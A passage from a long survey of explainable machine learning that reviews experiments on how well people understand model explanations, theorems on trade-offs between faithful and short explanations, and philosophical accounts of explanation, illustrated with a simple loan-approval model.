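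Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in fictitious chemistry. Twenty-two students first tried to work out the rule from examples, and one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the questions, less than the 2.5 points that guessing would earn on the five yes/no questions alone. After reading rules that the learning program Metagol had found in the same examples, the same 21 averaged 5.24. Another 21 students, who saw Metagol's rules from the start, averaged 4.33. Comparing 4.33 with 1.76 is fairer, because neither group had taken the test before.

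Muggleton and colleagues describe this large gain as the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. But the students had learned almost nothing from the examples alone, so the gain was measured against a low baseline.

### Explanations that make people worse

An explanation can also score below self-study. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measure its effect as a difference:

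effect = (mean accuracy after studying the explanation) − (mean accuracy after studying examples alone)

They call the explanation beneficial if the effect is positive and harmful if it is negative.

They tested this with the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players occupy territories and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A learning program produced rules for winning in one, two or three moves, and the researchers turned the rules into text and pictures. In the main comparison, 29 people recruited online received these explanations during training, and 29 others saw only which moves were right.

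For wins in two moves, people with explanations did better than those without. For wins in one move there was no difference. For wins in three moves, the explanations lowered people's performance.

Ai and colleagues account for this pattern with a "cognitive window" that has two limits. An explanation doesn't help if applying it takes as much mental work as solving the problem directly. The rule for winning in one move doesn't help for this reason, since it only describes a move that wins. An explanation harms people if learning it means searching through too many possible strategies. With the four rule templates and two basic concepts in this game, *n* rules allow about 32ⁿ strategies. People recruited online could rarely describe more than two rules of the three-move strategy, and students no more than four, which correspond to about 1,000 and one million possible strategies. The full strategy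 has seven rules, which correspond to about 34 billion.

The explanation is plausible, but Ai and colleagues estimated the limit from the same results that the limit is meant to explain. The explanation needs to be tested with new people and a new game. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played well.

*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) connects the window with Michie's older idea that people understand a program when it has the right balance between what they must remember and what they must calculate. The loan model's table has 16 rows to remember but requires no calculation. The formula is easy to remember, but the reader has to work out each case.

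### Explanations written by language models

All these explanations relied on templates that experts wrote by hand for each subject. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this work instead. A learning program found a strategy for locating a faulty part in an electrical circuit, which was to choose the test that would rule out about half of the remaining possibilities, whatever its result. Language models then explained the strategy in plain English.

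Of the 144 people whose results the researchers analysed, 40 learned only from practice problems with feedback, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by an expert. Everyone then chose tests for circuits, for a blocked system of water pipes, and for finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works well for all of these problems. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of them.

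Before the trial, three language models had graded the explanations. They gave higher grades to the new ones than to the hand-written templates that had helped people in earlier studies, marking the templates down for lacking depth and context. Some of the highly graded explanations made the critical error of ignoring the circuit's structure, and the researchers had to remove them by hand. High grades from a language model therefore did not indicate that people would learn from an explanation.

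The short expert explanations did help one subgroup, the 56 people who had done well on their first problem. On circuits, they did about one standard deviation better with an expert's explanation than without one, but the language models' explanations gave them no advantage. Ai and colleagues suspect that the models' longer texts took more effort than the task did. They call the subgroup analysis exploratory, and a subgroup result in a trial with no overall effect is weak evidence. The models that wrote the explanations, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also old by now, so the trial is a stronger argument against the grading method than against language models as teachers.

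### Four tests that measure different things

Classifying new cases is only one way to test whether someone can use an explanation. Researchers use four main tests:

| Test | Example for the loan model | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | Will the model approve someone with steady income, high debt and no guarantor? | How the model treats this case |
| Say what would change it | Would a guarantor get this person approved? | How it treats this case and a similar one |
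| Spot an error | Is this approval a mistake? | How the model decides, and what it overlooks |
| Decide better with the system | Should the bank lend? | When to trust the model and when to overrule it |

In principle, anyone who can predict every output can also say what would change it, by predicting the output with and without a given change and comparing the two. But if the predictions are imperfect, the comparison can be less accurate than either one. If a person predicts yes/no outputs with 90% accuracy and the errors are independent, the comparison is right when both predictions are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time.

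Spotting a model's errors takes knowledge that no explanation of the model contains. Suppose an applicant's guarantor has just gone bankrupt. Someone who knows the model's formula will correctly predict that it approves the application, but needs to know about the bankruptcy to see that the approval is a mistake.

Spotting more of a model's errors does not guarantee better decisions. Suppose a model is wrong about 10 loans in 100, and an explanation leads a bank employee to overrule five of the 10 mistakes and eight of the 90 correct decisions. The employee has caught half of the errors, but the bank now makes 87 correct decisions instead of 90.

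Researchers have read Michie's ultra-strong standard in two of these ways. Muggleton and colleagues test people on their own after the learning program has taught them. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) describes the standard as an improvement in *joint* performance, which is closer to people making better decisions with the system.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

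In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared three kinds of complexity. Participants read lists of rules about which meals or medicines suited various aliens. The researchers chose this subject because nobody has prior knowledge of it. A typical rule was that an alien wants certain kinds of food in certain weather or moods. Participants had to predict a suitable recommendation, check a given one, or say whether a change in circumstances would make a difference.

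The researchers wrote the rules themselves, so that they could vary one thing at a time:

- **Length.** Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each extra term in a rule's outcome about two.
- **New concepts.** Each additional concept, a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, added about six seconds.
- **Repetition.** Mentioning the same condition in more lines had no significant effect.

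New concepts had a clear effect for both meals and medicines, but length had a statistically clear effect for only one of them.

People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time instead of naming it once and then using the name. For the loan model, this would favour "approve if income is steady and debt is low, or if there is a guarantor" over "an applicant is *solid* if income is steady and debt is low; approve if the applicant is solid or has a guarantor". The result is surprising, since names shorten a long explanation. Lage and colleagues suggest that names may make rules harder to scan, because the reader has to look for the conditions elsewhere. This result and the weak effect of the "parent" helper in Osnabrück are reasons not to assume that a more compact explanation is easier to use.

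None of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. By Muggleton and colleagues' definition, the complicated rules would be no less comprehensible than the simple ones, differing only in how long people took to use them. But Lage and colleagues told people to put accuracy before speed, and the rules stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember them. They also kept only the participants who passed practice questions, 367 of the 900 recruited. Complexity might well have reduced accuracy among the other 533.

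The kind of question did affect accuracy. People made significantly more mistakes when judging the effect of a change than when predicting a recommendation, and they usually took longer to answer.

### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

The best evidence that the tests can give different results comes from four experiments with 3,800 people, reported by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the formula, which added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. The apartments and predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour had to come from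 how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best, while those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even those who saw no formula.

Being able to predict the model's output didn't help people use it. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw eight features and no formula. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates, because the model's predictions were more accurate than people's own.

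The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model does not account for this odd combination and adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, so its price is far too high. People who had seen a formula stayed closer to this price than people who had not, even though the formula showed exactly why it was inflated.

A second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, gave the same results. Two more experiments narrowed down the cause. When people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Among people who hadn't done this, a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed most or all of the formula's harmful effect. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers probably distracted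 people from the apartment itself.

These results do not show that transparent models make people careless in general. The participants were members of the public, the model was a simple sum, and a one-line warning largely solved the problem. The researchers used the formula to invent an apartment that the model would get wrong, which would have been much harder with a black box. An expert with time to look for a model's weaknesses may therefore benefit from seeing the formula, even if it distracts people who are pricing apartments.

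### Feeling that one understands

The cheapest way to measure comprehensibility is to ask people whether they understood. Their answers are unreliable.

In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, people with the two-feature formula said they were about a quarter of a point more confident in the model's predictions, on a five-point scale, than people with eight features and no formula. Their estimates were no closer to those predictions, and the difference in confidence did not recur in the second experiment.

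*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) compared people's confidence with their scores on questions about LIME and SHAP explanations. The median score was 14 among people with average confidence, 10 among the most confident and 11 among the least. The average-confidence group had only seven people, so these figures are only suggestive. People who were both experienced and confident often hurried through the questions about LIME and scored lower than those who took their time.

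Lage and colleagues found that people's ratings of how easy an explanation was to use largely followed how long they took, while accuracy hardly varied with complexity. A feeling of ease may therefore be a fair sign that someone will answer quickly, and a poor sign that they will answer correctly. (The participants earned money by the task, which gave them a reason to prefer quick ones.)

An explanation can also persuade people without improving their decisions. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) tested two kinds of explanation for a system that advises people with diabetes. One kind gave a rule and the other gave an example, and both contrasted the advice with an alternative. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. Both kinds made people more inclined to follow its advice, even when the advice was wrong, and neither led to better decisions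 than no explanation. If the study had measured only how often people accepted the advice, both kinds would have seemed successful.

### What a definition has to fix

Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, cite Muggleton and colleagues' definitions to reject Christoph Molnar's statement that interpretability has no mathematical definition. They are right that *C*(*S*, *P*) is exact as a formula. But it yields a number only after someone has made several choices, and the experiments show that each can change the result:

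- **The people.** The same family relations were easy for students at Imperial and harder for those in Osnabrück. In the study of LIME and SHAP, more experienced people scored higher with SHAP and lower with LIME, so which explainer is easier to understand may depend on who is asked.
- **Their prior knowledge.** Kovalerchuk and colleagues point out that a doctor can follow a rule, apply it to new patients and still not see why it should work. They call such a model *explainable* but not *explained*, because it doesn't yet fit what the doctor knows about medicine. A classification test can't detect this difference.
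- **The task.** The two-feature formula was the best explanation for predicting the model and worse than none for correcting its price for the odd apartment.
- **The time, and whether the explanation stays in view.** Lage and colleagues' participants could reread the rules, and complexity cost them seconds. Had they needed to remember the rules, it might have cost them correct answers.
- **The cases.** Like fidelity, the score depends on which inputs are in the test.
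- **The comparison.** A rule can look excellent next to examples that teach people nothing and useless next to a good textbook.

Once these are settled, one can state an exact condition. For example, an explanation of the loan model is comprehensible to first-time applicants if, after reading it for two minutes and without looking at it again, they predict the model's decisions on the bank's real applications with an average accuracy of at least 90%. Comprehensibility is then both relative and exact, like the solubility of salt, which has a definite value only for a given liquid at a given temperature.

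The comparison with salt has limits, though. Chemists agree on standard conditions, but researchers who study explanations have none, so two published scores are rarely comparable. An average also hides differences between individual scores. If half the applicants score 100% and the other half 80%, the average is 90%, and the explanation passes even though half the applicants would misjudge one case in five. A bank that must give each refused applicant an explanation would need a condition on individual scores, such as a minimum that 95% of applicants must reach.

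People can also get a high score without understanding much. The loan model has only 16 inputs, so a patient reader could memorise the table and never notice that home ownership makes no difference. Requiring people to classify *new* cases is meant to prevent this, but it works only if there are far more cases than anyone could memorise. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a more demanding test for explanations of scientific discoveries: whether scientists taught by an AI can solve problems or design experiments that were beyond them before. It also notes that different scientists may need different explanations, so the result of even this test would apply only to a particular group.

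If comprehensibility only affects how good an explanation is, its dependence on the reader is harmless, because a bank can write different letters to different customers. The dependence matters more if comprehensibility determines whether something is an explanation at all. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* takes the view that, in practical settings, something is an explanation only if it fulfils an explanatory function for its user. The same formula could then be an explanation for a logician but not for a loan applicant.

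## Where the criteria conflict

A bank could describe the loan model to its customers in at least three ways:

| Explanation | Soundness | Share of the 16 inputs it applies to | Features named |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Has a guarantor, so approve" | 100% precision | 50% | 1 |
| "Approve only with a guarantor" | 87.5% fidelity | 100% | 1 |
| "Approve if income is steady and debt is low, or if there is a guarantor" | 100% fidelity | 100% | 3 |

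Comprehensibility is missing from the table because only a test with readers could supply a score.

The explanations that name only one feature either leave out half the inputs or get two inputs wrong. Avoiding both faults takes at least three features, because any surrogate that uses only two of the four gets at least two inputs wrong. For example, a surrogate that uses only income and the guarantor can't tell which applicants with steady income and no guarantor the model approves and which it refuses.

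Soundness, or correctness, is easy to achieve by itself. In *On the Tradeoff Between Correctness and Completeness in Argumentative Explainable AI*, Potyka, Yin and Toni study explanations made up of arguments for and against a class, and point out that an explanation with no arguments passes their test of correctness. Covering more of the model's behaviour requires arguments about combinations of features, such as a university degree that matters only when income is not high. They warn that these arguments can make an explanation harder to follow.

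### Whether an explanation has to be wrong

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations "must be wrong." Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that reproduces most of a black box's behaviour. If it reproduced all of that behaviour, it would equal the original model, which would then be unnecessary and would have been interpretable all along. An explanation of a true black box must therefore differ from it somewhere. Rudin adds that if an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a reader who can't tell which 10% is wrong has no good reason to trust the rest.

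Two models can give the same outputs and still differ greatly in length, and the argument doesn't account for this. If a bank stored a ten-feature version of the loan model as a table with 1,024 rows, nobody could understand the table by reading it, but the formula would reproduce every row and fit on one line. Rudin could answer that the bank should replace the table with the formula, which is good advice, but the formula still wouldn't be wrong as an explanation of the table.

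This reply works only if the stored model is longer than it needs to be. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, makes the condition exact with Kolmogorov complexity, the length *K* of the shortest program that computes a function. For a model *f* and an explanation *g*:

if *K*(*g*) < *K*(*f*) − *c*, then *g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*) for at least one input *x*

where *c* is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The proof takes one step. If *g* and *f* agreed on every input, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*, so *f* could not have a higher complexity than *g*.

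Most possible models have no description much shorter than their table of outputs. Ten yes/no features allow 2¹⁰²⁴ different models, but there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ descriptions of 1,000 bits or less. Fewer than one model in eight million therefore has a description even 24 bits shorter than its table. Many trained models probably do have shorter descriptions, because learning from examples works only where there is some pattern to learn. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so a bank that fails to find an exact short description of its network usually can't tell whether one exists.

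Rao's theorem also guarantees only a single error. A much shorter explanation might be right about every other input, and an error on one input in a trillion may never affect anyone.

An explanation with perfect fidelity can still misdescribe the process inside the model, as the formula does if the bank's program looks up its answers. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could use race to predict the scores well even if COMPAS does not use race at all.

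Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, extend the argument to models that generate text or images. Let *Q*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that a model gives to an output *y* for the input *x*, and let *C*(*y* | *x*) be the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*. Apart from a constant and a small logarithmic term, they prove that

−log *Q*(*y* | *x*) + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ *C*(*y* | *x*)

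A completely faithful explanation lets a reader calculate the model's probabilities as precisely as they like. The reader can then use them to encode *y* in about −log *Q*(*y* | *x*) bits, since likely outputs can have short codes. The explanation and the code together describe *y*, so their combined length can't be less than the length of its shortest description.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that an explanation cannot be both short and completely faithful when the model performs well in a complex environment. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness in most applications.

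The inequality is weaker than this conclusion suggests. It places no useful limit on explanations of the loan model, because a single "yes" or "no" always has a very short description. It also allows short explanations of outputs that are complicated only because they are random. A record of 1,000 fair coin flips usually takes about 1,000 bits to describe. The best possible model gives each sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so −log *Q* is also 1,000. The explanation can still be very short: "each flip is independent and has a 50% chance of heads". Suzuki and Wang measure performance by −log *Q*, so by their standard even this model performs badly. The bound matters for outputs that are long and complicated but still predictable. Even for these, it doesn't limit the accuracy of a short explanation that is allowed a few errors.

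### Accuracy against size

A bank could avoid the problem by using a model small enough to read. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data with meaningful features such as age or income, so the small model may be about as accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data, which improved performance more than the choice of algorithm did. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts new arrests equally well.

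Images are harder, but a small model can handle the easy ones and pass the rest to a large one. In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) train trees that can defer to a black box at some of their end points. For the loan model, such a tree could approve anyone with a guarantor, refuse anyone with neither a guarantor nor steady income, and defer on everyone else. It uses only two features and explains 12 of the 16 outputs without an error. An ordinary surrogate with the same two features covers all 16 but gets two wrong. Deferring avoids these errors by leaving four outputs unexplained.

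Schwartz and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds. Their system first detects traits that people can recognise, then uses them to identify the species. A tree at most eight questions deep, together with the black box, was as accurate as a system that used a network with 60,000 parameters for the second step. The tree explained its decision for 57% of the photographs, but only partially, because it doesn't explain how the system detected the traits. The researchers also compared three ways of building the trees on 15 other datasets, and the average error rates were within 0.6 percentage points of one another. Better ways of building trees therefore seem unlikely to remove much of the trade-off.

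One might expect the necessary size to grow gradually as the required accuracy rises. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, prove that this is not how guarantees work for decision trees that ask questions from a simple family. If the guarantee must hold for every possible mix of inputs, there are only three cases. They illustrate them with a model that outputs "yes" for points inside a circle:

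- **No tree is accurate enough.** This happens if the questions concern only a point's height, because points at the same height can lie inside or outside the circle.
- **Trees can reach any accuracy, but nothing limits their depth.** This happens if the questions can use any straight line. Inputs may crowd ever closer to the edge of the circle, and separating them takes more and more lines.
- **One fixed depth is enough for every level of accuracy.** This happens if no inputs fall in a thin ring around the circle. A polygon drawn inside the ring then separates the two classes exactly.

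The loan model belongs to the last group because a tree three questions deep reproduces it. But a fixed depth can still be large. Any model with 40 yes/no features has an exact tree at most 40 questions deep, and that tree could have a trillion end points.

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, instead set a maximum number of features and look for the set within that limit that best determines the model's output. Like Bassan and colleagues, they score each set by the chance that two applicants who match on those features get the same output.

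Adding the most useful feature at each step can miss features that are useful only in combination. If a model approves people who have exactly one of two documents, knowing about either document alone doesn't help predict the output, but knowing about both determines it. Koriche and Bounia's method can detect such combinations, and with high probability it finds a set whose score is within a chosen margin of the best. But its guaranteed running time rises steeply with the limit on the set's size, because it depends on a term (*ck*/*ε*)ᵏ, where *c* is the largest number of values a feature can take, *k* the size limit and *ε* the margin. For yes/no features, a limit of five and a margin of 0.1, this term is ten billion.

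### Four properties that no attribution method combines

Feature attributions can be short, but their desirable properties conflict in other ways. (So do some requirements for counterfactual explainers.) Jia, Saowakon and colleagues (2023), in *Sound Explanation for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, consider methods that compare an input with a baseline input and divide the difference in output among the features. They prove that no such method has all four of these properties:

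- **Specificity:** a feature that never affects the output scores zero.
- **Additivity:** if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.
- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline.
- **Baseline invariance:** the ranking of the features stays the same if someone replaces the baseline with another that has the same output.

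The proof starts from an older result in game theory, which is that any method with the first three properties is an average of *path methods*. These work like integrated gradients but need not follow a straight line. Jia and colleagues then need only one model for which path methods violate baseline invariance, and they use a model that subtracts one number from another.

In their example, with the numbers shifted so that none are negative, a bank scores applicants by savings minus debts, in units of $10,000. An applicant with savings of 2 and debts of 1 scores 1. Compared with someone with no savings or debts, the applicant gains 2 from savings and loses 1 through debts. Compared with someone with savings and debts of 2 each, the applicant gains nothing from savings and 1 from lower debts. Both baselines score 0, but savings rank first in the first comparison and debts rank first in the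 second.

The four properties conflict only as a group, since simple methods can have any three of them:

| Property given up | A method with the other three |
|---|---|
| Specificity | Divide the total equally among all features |
| Additivity | Divide the total equally among the features that the model uses |
| Completeness | Report the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature at the input |
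| Baseline invariance | Integrated gradients |

Equal shares are useless as explanations, so having most of these properties doesn't show that a method is good. Restricting the method to simple models doesn't help either, because the bank's score is already linear.

A better reply is that baseline invariance should not be required. Jia and colleagues defend it because the usual baselines are arbitrary. For a photograph, a black image is no more natural a starting point than a white or grey one. But the two comparisons in the savings example answer different questions, and both answers are correct. If the bank names the person it compares the applicant with, the change in ranking is no longer a contradiction.

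Jia and colleagues instead recommend giving up scores and showing people all the information that determines the output, in a form they can understand. They tried this on models that predict cancer from medical records by removing as many features as possible, and the models lost very little accuracy. For pancreatic cancer, they cut the features from 5,427 to 83, and the chance that the model ranks a random patient who develops the cancer above one who doesn't fell from 83.4% to 82.6%. For liver cancer, they cut the features from 5,610 to 86, and the chance fell from 92.6% to 92.2%. Doctors can check the list of 83 features, but it doesn't show them how the neural network combines those features to make a prediction.

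### Whether scores predict the effect of a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves that, for any method that is complete and *linear*, a positive score for income does not guarantee that more income would help. A linear method treats features separately when the model does. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose the model's only feature is income, which has five equally common levels, and the applicant is at level 3. Completeness then requires income's score to equal the model's output for the applicant minus its average output.

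| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 (applicant) | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Q | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| R | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

Income has the same score in P and Q, but moving up one level helps the applicant under P and hurts the applicant under Q. P and R produce the same outputs at the applicant's level and the neighbouring levels, yet their income scores have opposite signs. The score depends on an average that includes the outputs at levels 1 and 5, which don't show the effect of a small change from level 3.

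The general proof uses the same idea. For any behaviour near the applicant and any score, it constructs a model with both by adjusting the model's outputs further from the applicant. The model ignores all the other features, so every complete and linear method must give it the same score. The proof assumes that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood of interest and that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain the ones it constructs. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet the second condition.

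Now suppose someone uses the score to decide whether the output rises or falls with income. Let *p* be their chance of being right about the rising model that is hardest for them to recognise, and *q* the same for falling models. The theorem implies that

*p* + *q* ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no way of using the score has a better guarantee than the coin.

This result concerns the worst case, and trained networks might rarely resemble P and Q. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* therefore tests ten networks for each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. The researchers changed features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores could be used to tell the direction of the effect, or to tell whether the effect was sizeable. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did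 much better on the tables, but not on the images.

There are several ways around the theorem. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour. For extremely small changes to the input, the gradient shows how the output changes. Otherwise, one can change the input and run the model again. Applicant B's low debt had a positive SHAP score, but one run with high debt shows that the model would still approve B because of the guarantor.

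Testing the model directly takes more work when there are many possible changes. Suppose someone wants to know whether altering ten pixels by 5% can move a network's output by more than 1%. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting such an effect. That is a lot of runs for one question, but a computer can do them, and the scores don't provide that guarantee.

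### Readers with limited attention

None of these theorems involves a reader. Kulesza and colleagues examined how soundness and completeness affect people's understanding in their experiment with the music recommender. The 17 participants, none of whom had a background in computer science, each received one of four combinations on paper:

| Soundness | Completeness | Explanation of the choice of songs | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole system |
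|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Four of the system's 100 decision trees | 15 | Yes |
| Medium | Medium | One tree that imitates the hundred | 10 | No |
| High | Low | Four of the 100 trees | 5 | No |
| Low | High | One tree that asks about a single feature | 15 | Yes |

Participants listened to up to eight recommended songs, and after each one a researcher asked them why they thought the system had chosen it. The researchers subtracted each person's incorrect statements from the correct ones, included the answers to a final questionnaire, and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

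People whose explanations were both highly sound and highly complete got three of the four best scores, and only they correctly described how the system chose songs. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to work best. Most people with medium explanations scored low, and those whose explanations were highly sound but much less complete were among the worst. The best score was 8.4, so nobody understood the system perfectly.

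People in the two groups with highly sound explanations expressed uncertainty or asked for more details 7.0 times on average, compared with 3.3 times in the other groups. Explanations with low soundness and high completeness seemed to give the most benefit for the effort, but they reduced trust. The three lowest trust ratings came from the group that received them, and one member couldn't understand why the explanations kept mentioning loudness and nothing else. However, people didn't distinguish falsehood from omission. This group also rated its explanations as incomplete, although they were among the most complete in the study.

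Each group had only four or five people, so one unusually attentive person could change a group's result considerably, and Kulesza and colleagues describe the study as qualitative. They also tested only four combinations, none of them low on both criteria. The sounder explanations were also longer, since four decision trees take up more space than one question about loudness. The extra uncertainty may therefore have come from the explanations' length rather than their accuracy.

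In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) gave 32 people either a summary or a detailed account of the data used to train an AI system, and showed it either all at once or step by step. Detailed explanations took more mental effort, but people preferred them and reported more trust, fairness and understanding. Showing the information in steps did not effectively reduce the effort, though people felt they learned more.

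*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), a web page by Anik about the same experiment, reports that showing details in steps kept effort about as low as with summaries and led people to write the best critiques of the system, which recommended real estate. It also reports that people preferred the summaries. The published paper's abstract contradicts the page on both effort and preference, and is the safer source. The claim about better critiques needs more support than the page gives it.

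Both experiments suggest that designers can be too quick to shorten explanations. Kulesza and colleagues scored people's understanding of how a recommender works, whereas the benefits in Anik and Bunt's abstract are people's own impressions of an explanation of training data. Such impressions can be misleading, as the experiments on apartment prices and diabetes advice showed.

### Which conflicts are mathematical

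Some conflicts between the criteria follow from theorems, so better writing or more patient reading can't remove them. If a model is already close to its shortest description, any much shorter explanation will be wrong about some input. No attribution method can have all four of Jia and colleagues' properties, and complete, linear scores don't guarantee a correct prediction about the effect of a change. But each theorem applies only to a precise set of demands, and a bank can often change those demands by accepting a few errors, naming a baseline or running the model again.

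Other conflicts come from the language of the explanation. For the model that approves anyone with at least 10 of 20 good features, a complete list of minimal sufficient reasons could have 184,756 entries, because each entry can only name a set of features. In that language, completeness conflicts with compactness. In a language that can also count features, "at least 10 of these 20 features" is sound, complete and short.

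Limited attention causes a third kind of conflict, and its severity depends on the reader. An exact rule that fills ten pages is too long for a loan applicant with two minutes but usable for an auditor with a week. In Kulesza and colleagues' experiment, the people who understood the system best had explanations that were both sound and complete, so those two criteria did not conflict there, but both took up the reader's time. Better presentation may save some of that time, though showing the same details in steps did not reduce the reader's work much in Anik and Bunt's experiment.

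## Definitions borrowed from the philosophy of science

A bank can weigh an explanation's soundness against its length only once it has something that counts as an explanation. Philosophers of science have been trying to define explanation since the 1940s, and some think their definitions apply to machine learning unchanged. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) lists philosophers on both sides of that question.

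### Explaining by deduction

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, recent discussion began with the *deductive-nomological* model ("nomological" means "concerning laws"). Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published its classic statement in 1948. On this model, to explain an event is to deduce a description of it from general laws and particular facts. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, give the example of an oar that looks bent when it is half under water. The laws of refraction, together with the particular facts that the oar is straight and partly under water, entail that it will look bent.

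A deduction has to meet four conditions to count as an explanation:

- The conclusion must be true if the premises are.
- At least one premise is a law, and the conclusion would not follow without it.
- The laws are general, so they do not refer to particular people or things.
- All the premises are true. Philosophers call this condition *factivity*.

The loan model seems to fit. The model approves everyone with a guarantor, and applicant A has a guarantor, so it follows that the model approves A. Any sufficient reason gives a deduction of this kind, because it guarantees the output. (A rule about one bank's model may not be general enough to be a law, but the two classic counterexamples don't depend on that.)

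One counterexample concerns irrelevance. Someone casts a spell on some table salt and puts it in water, where it dissolves. All hexed salt dissolves in water, and this is hexed salt, so it follows that it dissolves. Both premises are true, but the spell had nothing to do with it. The same thing can happen with the loan model:

1. The model approves every homeowner with a guarantor.
2. Applicant A is a homeowner with a guarantor.
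3. Therefore, the model approves A.

This deduction is valid, its premises are true, and it needs its general rule, but it cites home ownership, which never affects the model. So truth, validity and a general rule are not enough for a proper explanation. One remedy is to forbid unnecessary features, as the definition of an abductive explanation does. The philosopher Michael Strevens proposes a similar remedy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes his account as removing or weakening every premise that is stronger than the deduction needs.

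The other counterexample concerns direction. Given the angle of the sun, one can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, or the height of the pole from the length of the shadow. Only the first deduction explains anything. In the loan model:

1. Everyone the model refuses lacks a guarantor.
2. The model refused this applicant.
3. Therefore, this applicant lacks a guarantor.

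A bank employee could use this deduction to find out that there was no guarantor, but the refusal doesn't explain why there was none. The deduction has no unnecessary features, so forbidding them wouldn't rule it out. Even a minimal deduction from truths can therefore fail to explain its conclusion.

Both counterexamples show that the definition is too wide, but it may also be too narrow. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, explains why a window shattered with "because a rock was thrown at it", which mentions no law. A defender of Hempel can reply that the speaker takes a law about glass for granted. Räz reports that philosophers soon found the deductive model inadequate and have not agreed on a successor.

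### What later accounts add

Hempel extended the deductive-nomological model of explanation to laws that give only probabilities. In an *inductive-statistical* explanation, the laws and facts make the event highly probable instead of certain. Such an explanation can still cite irrelevant facts. For example, hexed salt is highly likely to dissolve in water, but the hex has nothing to do with it.

Wesley Salmon replaced high probability with *statistical relevance*. A feature is statistically relevant to an event if it changes the event's probability. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, the loan model approves 62.5% of homeowners and 62.5% of everyone else, so home ownership is irrelevant. Steady income is relevant because it raises the share approved to 75%. But relevance is symmetric. Half of all applicants lack a guarantor, while all refused applicants do, so a refusal is statistically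 relevant to the lack of a guarantor.

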